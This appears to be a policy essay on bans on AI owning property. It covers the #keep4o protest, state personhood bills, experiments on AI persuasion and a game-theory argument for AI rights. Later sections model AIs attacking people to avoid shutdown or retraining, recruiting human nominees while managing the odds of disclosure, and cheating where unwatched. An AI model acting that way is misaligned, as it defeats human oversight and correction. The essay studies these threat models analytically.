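People with no financial stake have campaigned much harder for an AI model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, with almost no notice, users protested on X under #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first days of the protest. One user wrote of a character called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." About 27 per cent of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work.

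The posts came from only 381 accounts, but within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The same announcement, on 29 January 2026, gave about two weeks' notice that OpenAI would withdraw the model permanently. OpenAI said it was doing this because its newer models now had a better personality and more settings for warmth, only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used.

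The second protest was larger. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that posting peaked around the February retirement. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported more than 13,000 signatures on a petition by 2 February, and RazomUA's *Over 22,000 signatures to keep GPT‑4o* gives the later total. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement demanded that OpenAI restore the model, publish its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which would let others run it) and apologise. It also asked the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate Banking Committee to investigate and threatened a mass cancellation of subscriptions, but OpenAI still retired the model.

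The smaller protest succeeded and the larger one failed, so the number of posts can't have mattered most. A likelier explanation is that many paying customers were still using GPT-4o in August and most had moved on by February. The movement disputes this because most of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users had free accounts and couldn't select the model. It is right that the 0.1 per cent figure makes the model's following look small. But 0.1 per cent of 800 million is 800,000 people, or 190,000 if the percentage applies to the 190 million daily users in Lopez's estimate. If all 22,000 signatories were among them, between 3 and 12 per cent of the model's remaining users signed. Most people who chose GPT-4o every day didn't even sign, as Olson would expect.

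The campaign also overstated its evidence. It claims in its press release that Lai proved the revolt was mathematically predictable, because the share of posts about rights rose from 14.9 to 51.6 per cent when users lost their choice of model. The 51.6 per cent is a share of 31 posts that used words like "forced", and Lai calls the pattern suggestive and does not claim a cause.

The campaign's demands had little to do with AI wealth. Wu found a specific demand in 27,560 posts. In 46 per cent of these, the demand was for OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions, and in 42 per cent it was for access to the model. About 12 per cent raised rights or welfare, a category that combined people's rights with those of AI. None of Wu's categories concerned an AI's right to own property. These shares are rough because Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the disputed model,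 and had not finished checking how it had labelled the demands.

The users wanted the model to keep running, and that can matter more for selection than having a bank account. If OpenAI had published the weights, anyone with suitable computers could have run copies that the company could not withdraw. Only 3.5 per cent of the posts with demands asked for this or some other form of long-term preservation, but some people started building their own versions without waiting for OpenAI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported on them in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, three days before OpenAI retired the model.

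### Rights campaigns and the votes on personhood

OpenAI's reversal in August 2025, which lasted about six months, is the clearest case of such a campaign changing a company's decision. Anthropic's promise in late 2025 to preserve its models' weights may be another. Brakel mentions that more than a hundred people attended a funeral for one of its models, Claude 3 Sonnet, and users' feelings may have influenced Anthropic's decision. The petition *Save GPT-4o* (2026) cites the promise as a precedent, but that is not evidence that users influenced it.

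The United Foundation for AI Rights (UFAIR) wants more than the survival of one model. According to Brakel, who opposes AI personhood, it has compared bans on personhood to laws that once denied women the vote, and is asking for "thick" personhood. That would include the rights to own property and to vote, so a legislature that granted it would have to abandon any ban like the one in Ohio's House Bill 469.

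No campaign for AI rights appears to have won a change in the law, and several legislatures moved the other way during the GPT-4o protest. Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 in March 2026 for a bill denying AI personhood, according to The Regulatory Review. A similar bill passed Tennessee's Senate 26 to 6 and its House 93 to 2 the following month, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Oklahoma's bill later stalled in the state Senate, but this is weak evidence of pressure from campaigners because legislatures drop many bills for lack of time.

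Public opinion is also against them. Brakel cites a June 2026 poll in which 77 per cent of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11 per cent said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Eleven per cent of American voters is still many millions of people, far more than signed the GPT-4o petition. But most of them probably don't care enough to do more than answer a poll.

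People's attachment to chatbots may have helped the bills, although a campaigner would treat it as evidence that the relationships matter. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, told Public Radio Tulsa that people were trying to marry AI companions and that there was a lot of confusion about whether AI was sentient. He took this as a reason to legislate quickly. Fox News, writing about Ohio's bill, cited a marketing firm's survey in which 22 per cent of users reported an emotional connection with a chatbot.

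Restricting AI's legal rights may become harder if more people grow attached to chatbots. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of early reactions to the model's removal, describes a limited period in which regulators can act before too many people have formed attachments. The votes in Oklahoma and Tennessee suggest that this period had not ended by spring 2026, at least for laws on personhood. A property ban might also provoke less anger than the loss of GPT-4o did, because users whose chatbots never had bank accounts would notice no difference.

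### What a ban does to the people with money at stake

A ban's effect on the people who profit from an AI system depends on whether anyone may hold money for it. If nobody may, the AI has no wealth to share with them. People who lost money when the ban began would have a reason to fight it, but those who might have profited years later can't organise, because they don't know they would have profited.

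A law like Ohio's would leave the money with a person, who can vote, testify to a committee and donate to candidates. In the required-holder case of the opening model, the agent earns 12 units and the holder passes on 4.8. If the holder keeps the other 7.2, it owes that income to the ban. It would lose the income if the ban were repealed, since the agent could then keep all its earnings, or if a stricter law stopped people holding money for AI. The holder therefore has a reason to defend the ban as it stands. Money market funds, which owed their growth to the cap on bank interest, were in much the same position when they argued against reserve rules in 1981.

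Some holders would prefer repeal, because legal title can make them liable for harm the agent causes and leave them with a tax bill of the kind Ayrey's lawyers feared. They would happily give up the title, or at least ask for a company or foundation to take on the risk.

The holders' votes would matter little, since 10,000 holders spread evenly over the country would come to only 23 in each of the 435 U.S. House districts. Their money and motives would matter more. GPT-4o's defenders had a cause but no assets, while most people who own crypto have no feelings about an AI. A ban that leaves an agent's money with whoever it has won over could give the same people both a cause and assets, as happened with Ayrey, who wanted the bot Truth Terminal to be independent and owned a large amount of its coin.

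If each of the 6,270 accounts in Wu's collection belonged to an American who held $5,000 for an AI system and gave a tenth of it to a campaign, together they would raise about $3.1 million. Crypto groups spent nearly $2 million trying to save Bryan Steil's congressional seat in Wisconsin, according to Grigera Naón, and he lost it. But the bills on AI property are in state legislatures, where campaigns are usually much cheaper.

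## Is an AI that recruits people more dangerous than one that owns assets?

If a ban on AI ownership shifts the advantage to AIs that are good at recruiting people, it makes people safer only if those AIs are less dangerous than AIs that own assets, or if the ban leaves few enough of them. The systems described so far differ in how much a ban would affect them and in who could stop them.

| System | Case in the model | What an ownership ban would change | Who could stop it | How visible it is |
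|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spore.fun's original agent | Earning through recruiting | Someone else would have to hold its coins | Its developers, its server company, X | High: public posts and a public wallet |
| Automaton's agents | No person needed until a ban creates a required holder | A person would have to hold the wallet | Conway Research, which sells them computing | Partial: people can trace a wallet, but not always its creator |
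| Truth Terminal | Earning through recruiting, with a person already holding the money | Almost nothing | Andy Ayrey | High |
| Memberless LLC | No ban, if courts accept the company | Perhaps nothing, since the company is the owner | A court that dissolves it | Low: registers usually omit members |
| A-corp | Required holder | Nothing, since people own the company | Its owner, and courts | High: registered and certified |
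| Agent hiring on RentAHuman | Separate routes | Nothing, if its principal owns the account | The principal, and the site | Partial: the site has records, but workers can't tell who hired them |
| Spiral personas | Recruiting alone | Nothing | Each user, and AI companies in part | Partial: posts are public, chats are not |

A ban on AI owning assets would most affect the agents of Spore.fun and Automaton, which depend on a known company for their computing. It would not affect spiral personas, and no single company could switch them off because users had already moved them between companies' models. That is a reason to worry more about AI that recruits people, though the table covers only systems that somebody noticed.

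### Human names and human liability

Money that a person holds for an AI system looks like that person's own money. Suppose investigators screen a million bank accounts, 100 of which hold money for AI systems. Their test catches 90 per cent of those accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It flags 90 accounts correctly and 9,999 wrongly, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

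Penalties also take less from an agent that recruits people. If a court takes $10,000 from an agent's own account, the agent has $10,000 less to spend on copies. If the court takes it from a holder who would have passed on 40 per cent, the agent loses only $4,000, or nothing if the holder pays the fine out of savings. The holder may quit, but an agent that recruits well can find another.

An AI that can persuade people to hold its money may also be able to persuade them to support a law. Wealth buys political influence too, but human supporters have legal rights of their own. Brakel fears that AI systems with free-speech rights would challenge even modest rules in court, such as labels on AI-generated content. An AI that recruits people doesn't need those rights itself, because a user who posts its manifesto already has them. Supporters can also vote, though there would probably be too few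 of them to decide many elections.

### How well AI persuades people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in total. In the first three, each participant rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a human or an AI system that argued for it, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. They compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

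The researchers tried hard to find people who could win. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The best four persuaders in most groups won prizes of £250 to £1,000.

| Who did the persuading | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
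| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved people by about 13 points. During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved by 1 point, which could be chance.

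AI's lead seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion. Participants mostly couldn't tell true claims from false ones, and both kinds persuaded them about equally well.

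The fourth experiment is closer to recruiting, because it measured what people did with money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. The canvassers raised 7 pence more per person than the non-political chat did, and AI raised 21 pence more. At six ten-minute conversations an hour, the AI's extra donations come to about £1.28, a little more than the dollar an hour MiniMax says its model costs to run, and a model can hold many conversations at once. But the researchers had given participants the £1, and people may be less generous to a chatbot raising money for its own server than to a children's charity.

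Most of the effect wore off. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again in September 2026, typically ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to tell from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about 4.5 months later. An AI that recruits someone to hold its money for years would have to keep persuading them. A companion chatbot that talks to its user every day could do that, but nobody has tested whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect.

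The experiments leave out much of what recruiting requires. None asked participants to hold money, keep a secret or break a law. The participants had signed up for paid surveys, and only strangers tried to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI may not be more persuasive than people the audience already knows and trusts. An AI that is good at changing opinions may also not be as good at getting people to act. Earlier research found that the two effects can be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information, which work best on opinions, work less well on political action. For the donations, the researchers instead told the AI to explain what each gift would achieve.

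AI companies produced this persuasive skill when they trained their models, so it exists whether or not legislators ban AI from owning assets. A ban would change whether an agent has a reason to use the skill on whoever controls its money. That person's scepticism might not protect them much. Among participants who began opposed to a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, though some may have moved only slightly, across the middle of the scale.

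### What money does without people

An AI that owns assets needs much less from people than one that recruits them. Suppose an agent starts with $10,000, earns 1 per cent a week after costs and reinvests it all. After five years it has about $133,000. Nobody has to approve that growth, though customers do agree to each purchase. The agent can rent another server as soon as it has the money, whereas a recruiter has to persuade somebody to rent one for it, and no spiral persona is known to have done so.

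An AI that owns assets also keeps them if it loses any one human helper. An AI that relies on one person to hold its assets loses them all if that person dies, steals them or loses interest. Recruiting more holders reduces this risk but makes disclosure more likely. If each holder has an independent 5 per cent chance of disclosing the arrangement in a given year, the chance that nobody does is 95 per cent with one holder and about 36 per cent (0.95 to the power of 20) with 20.

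The calculation assumes that one disclosure exposes the whole arrangement. If the accomplices don't know about one another, the agent may lose only one account per disclosure, or about one of its 20 accounts a year. People who believe they are helping a conscious being may not be hiding it at all. Many users of spiral personas posted about them openly, and exposure doesn't stop someone who is proud of what they are doing. If a law punished nominees, believers would have something to hide, but they might hide it well. If each had a 1 per cent chance of disclosing the secret in a given year, the probability that all 20 would keep it for that year would be 0.82.

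AIs that recruit people seem more dangerous for now. Some people who spread spiral personas suffered serious harm, while agents that tried to live on their own earnings mostly lost money. That could reverse once agents reliably earn more than they cost, because an agent can accumulate money without relying on recruits, who may refuse or change their minds. An agent with both its own earnings and a devoted person to hold its assets would be more dangerous than either, and a ban that allows nominees favours such agents. Virulence theory suggests that this kind of agent may be less likely to harm a holder who stays for years, because it would lose a lot by doing so.

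### The argument for letting AI own property

Another objection to a ban is that it removes a reason for AI systems to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein (2026) make this argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* about future systems that have goals people don't share, can plan strategically, and are strong enough to have some chance of resisting human control. They consider today's systems too weak.

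Under current law an AI system is its owner's property, so a company can switch off or retrain one with unwanted goals, and the police and courts will back the company. An AI system that foresees this has a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein call both moves "attack" and give these payoffs:

| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
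| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other doesn't. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects the worst.

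A right not to be switched off might not help either, because whatever it gives the AI comes from people. Suppose people may still make the AI work for them but must leave it t units. The AI obeys only if t is more than the 1,000 units it would get by fighting, and people prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone only if they keep more than 3,000. If 5,000 units are available, any t between 1,000 and 2,000 satisfies both conditions. If a slightly more destructive conflict leaves only 3,999, no value does, because t would have to be both above 1,000 and below 999.

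Salib and Goldstein assume that each trade under an enforceable contract gives people and AI 3 units of value each, so after 1,667 trades each side has more than the 5,000 it could have seized. For this to work, AI systems need property rights, because otherwise anyone could take what they earned.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means giving later gains less weight, and say that including it would generally only increase the number of exchanges needed. But with discounting, the total may never reach 5,000. If each exchange has a chance q of being the last, the expected total is 3/q, which exceeds 5,000 only if q is below 0.06 per cent. With one exchange a day, the chance that people revoke the rights or switch the AI off must therefore be below about 20 per cent a year. An AI that expected a higher chance would still do better by attacking people who left it alone. Larger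 gains from each exchange would raise this limit.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains a stable outcome even when both sides would gain from trade. If trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should trade only if it is at least 50 per cent sure that the other will. If trade is worth 14,000, 10 per cent is enough. They think enacting the rights would help by signalling that people intended to trade.

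On this argument, a property ban does harm in two ways, because it leaves an AI system with nothing a court can take and little to lose by fighting. Trading through a nominee is a poor substitute for owning property, since the nominee can keep the money, leaving the AI like a seller without a contract. Salib and Goldstein also point out that a capable AI without rights could still try to gain power by persuading people to help it.

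One objection is that ownership would speed up the growth of AI power. An agent could trade peacefully for ten years, spend its income on computing, and attack when it could no longer lose. Salib and Goldstein accept this possibility, but reply that conflict is practically certain without rights, so at worst rights delay it. That reply depends on the payoffs. Suppose people would lose 50 on average in an early conflict, and 100 in a later one against a stronger AI. If rights cut the chance of conflict from 100 to 40 per cent, the expected loss falls from 50 to 40. But if the chance without rights was only 30 per cent, the expected loss was 15, and granting rights raises it to 40. Salib and Goldstein chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest kind of conflict to escape, and mention that other models could fit.

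They would also attach duties to the rights. AI systems could not invest in weapons or political influence, or improve their own abilities without human oversight, and might have to record how they used their computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped an AI escape control, because it might cause no immediate harm. These duties resemble the conditions of the A-corp, which lets AI use property but keeps a human owner.

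The other objection is that trade may not deter a much stronger party. Salib and Goldstein answer with comparative advantage, the principle that it can be worth hiring someone who is worse than you at everything if your own time is better spent on other work. An AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers even if it could do the work better itself. But if it were short of energy, which people also need, it would have a reason to take theirs.

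Peace may also come on poor terms for people. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war destroys 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each expects 40 per cent from fighting and they can bargain over the remaining 20. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 95 per cent, it expects 76 per cent from fighting and people expect 4. A bargain is still possible, but people could get at most 24 per cent. An agent could also mix trade and conflict, trading honestly where people were watching and cheating where they weren't.

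### Which rules to combine

Legislators could combine a ban with limits on what an agent may spend from its principal's accounts, disclosure of which accounts an AI system directs, or duties on nominees. The opening model gives a rough idea of how these rules would affect selection on recruiting. The example again uses the required-holder agent, which has 4 units from its deployer, 12 units it earned and a recruiting skill of 4.

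| Rules | Resources | Selection on recruiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 0 |
| Ownership ban alone | 8.8 | 0.14 |
| Ban, and a spending limit of 2 units per account | 8 | 0.13 |
| Ban, and a spending limit of 2 units per agent | 6 | 0 |
| Ban, and disclosure that halves what every holder passes on | 6.4 | 0.09 |
| Ban, and disclosure that puts off only half-hearted holders | 6.4 | 0.19 |
| Ban, and professional nominees who pass on a fixed 40 per cent | 8.8 | 0 |
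| No ban, and a spending limit of 2 units per agent | 6 | 0 |

A spending limit works much better if it applies to each agent rather than each account. With a limit per account, an agent can spend more by recruiting more people to hold accounts for it. The table assumes that every 2 units of recruiting skill win the agent one more holder, so skill is worth almost as much as under the ban alone. A limit per agent removes the gain from extra holders, but enforcing it depends on disclosure of which accounts serve the same agent.

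Disclosure could lower or raise selection on recruiting. If it makes every holder half as generous, selection falls. If it drives away half-hearted holders while loyal ones stay, and so has the same effect as taking 2 units off every agent's recruiting skill, the agent is just as poor as in the first case but selection rises. Penalties on nominees probably work in the second way.

Duties that take away the nominee's discretion are more promising, as with a compliance officer who works for a flat fee. Legislators could also limit how much an agent may write to the person who approves its payments. In the debating experiment, limiting AI to about 55 words every 92 seconds cut its effect by 4.2 points, nearly a third.

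In the last row, the spending limit leaves the agent poorer than the ownership ban does and creates no gatekeeper to win over. But admirers can still help in kind. If they lend the agent computers worth 4 units, one for each unit of recruiting skill, selection on recruiting is 0.05 (1/20) without any rule and 0.10 (1/10) under the limit. The limit would also restrict ordinary firms that let software buy their supplies, so legislators would have to set it high enough for them, and it would then restrain only the richest agents.

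None of these rules covers spiral personas, because they have no account, holder or payments. A rule requiring users to label a chatbot's posts would cover them, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that researchers have not found that such labels make AI-written messages less persuasive.
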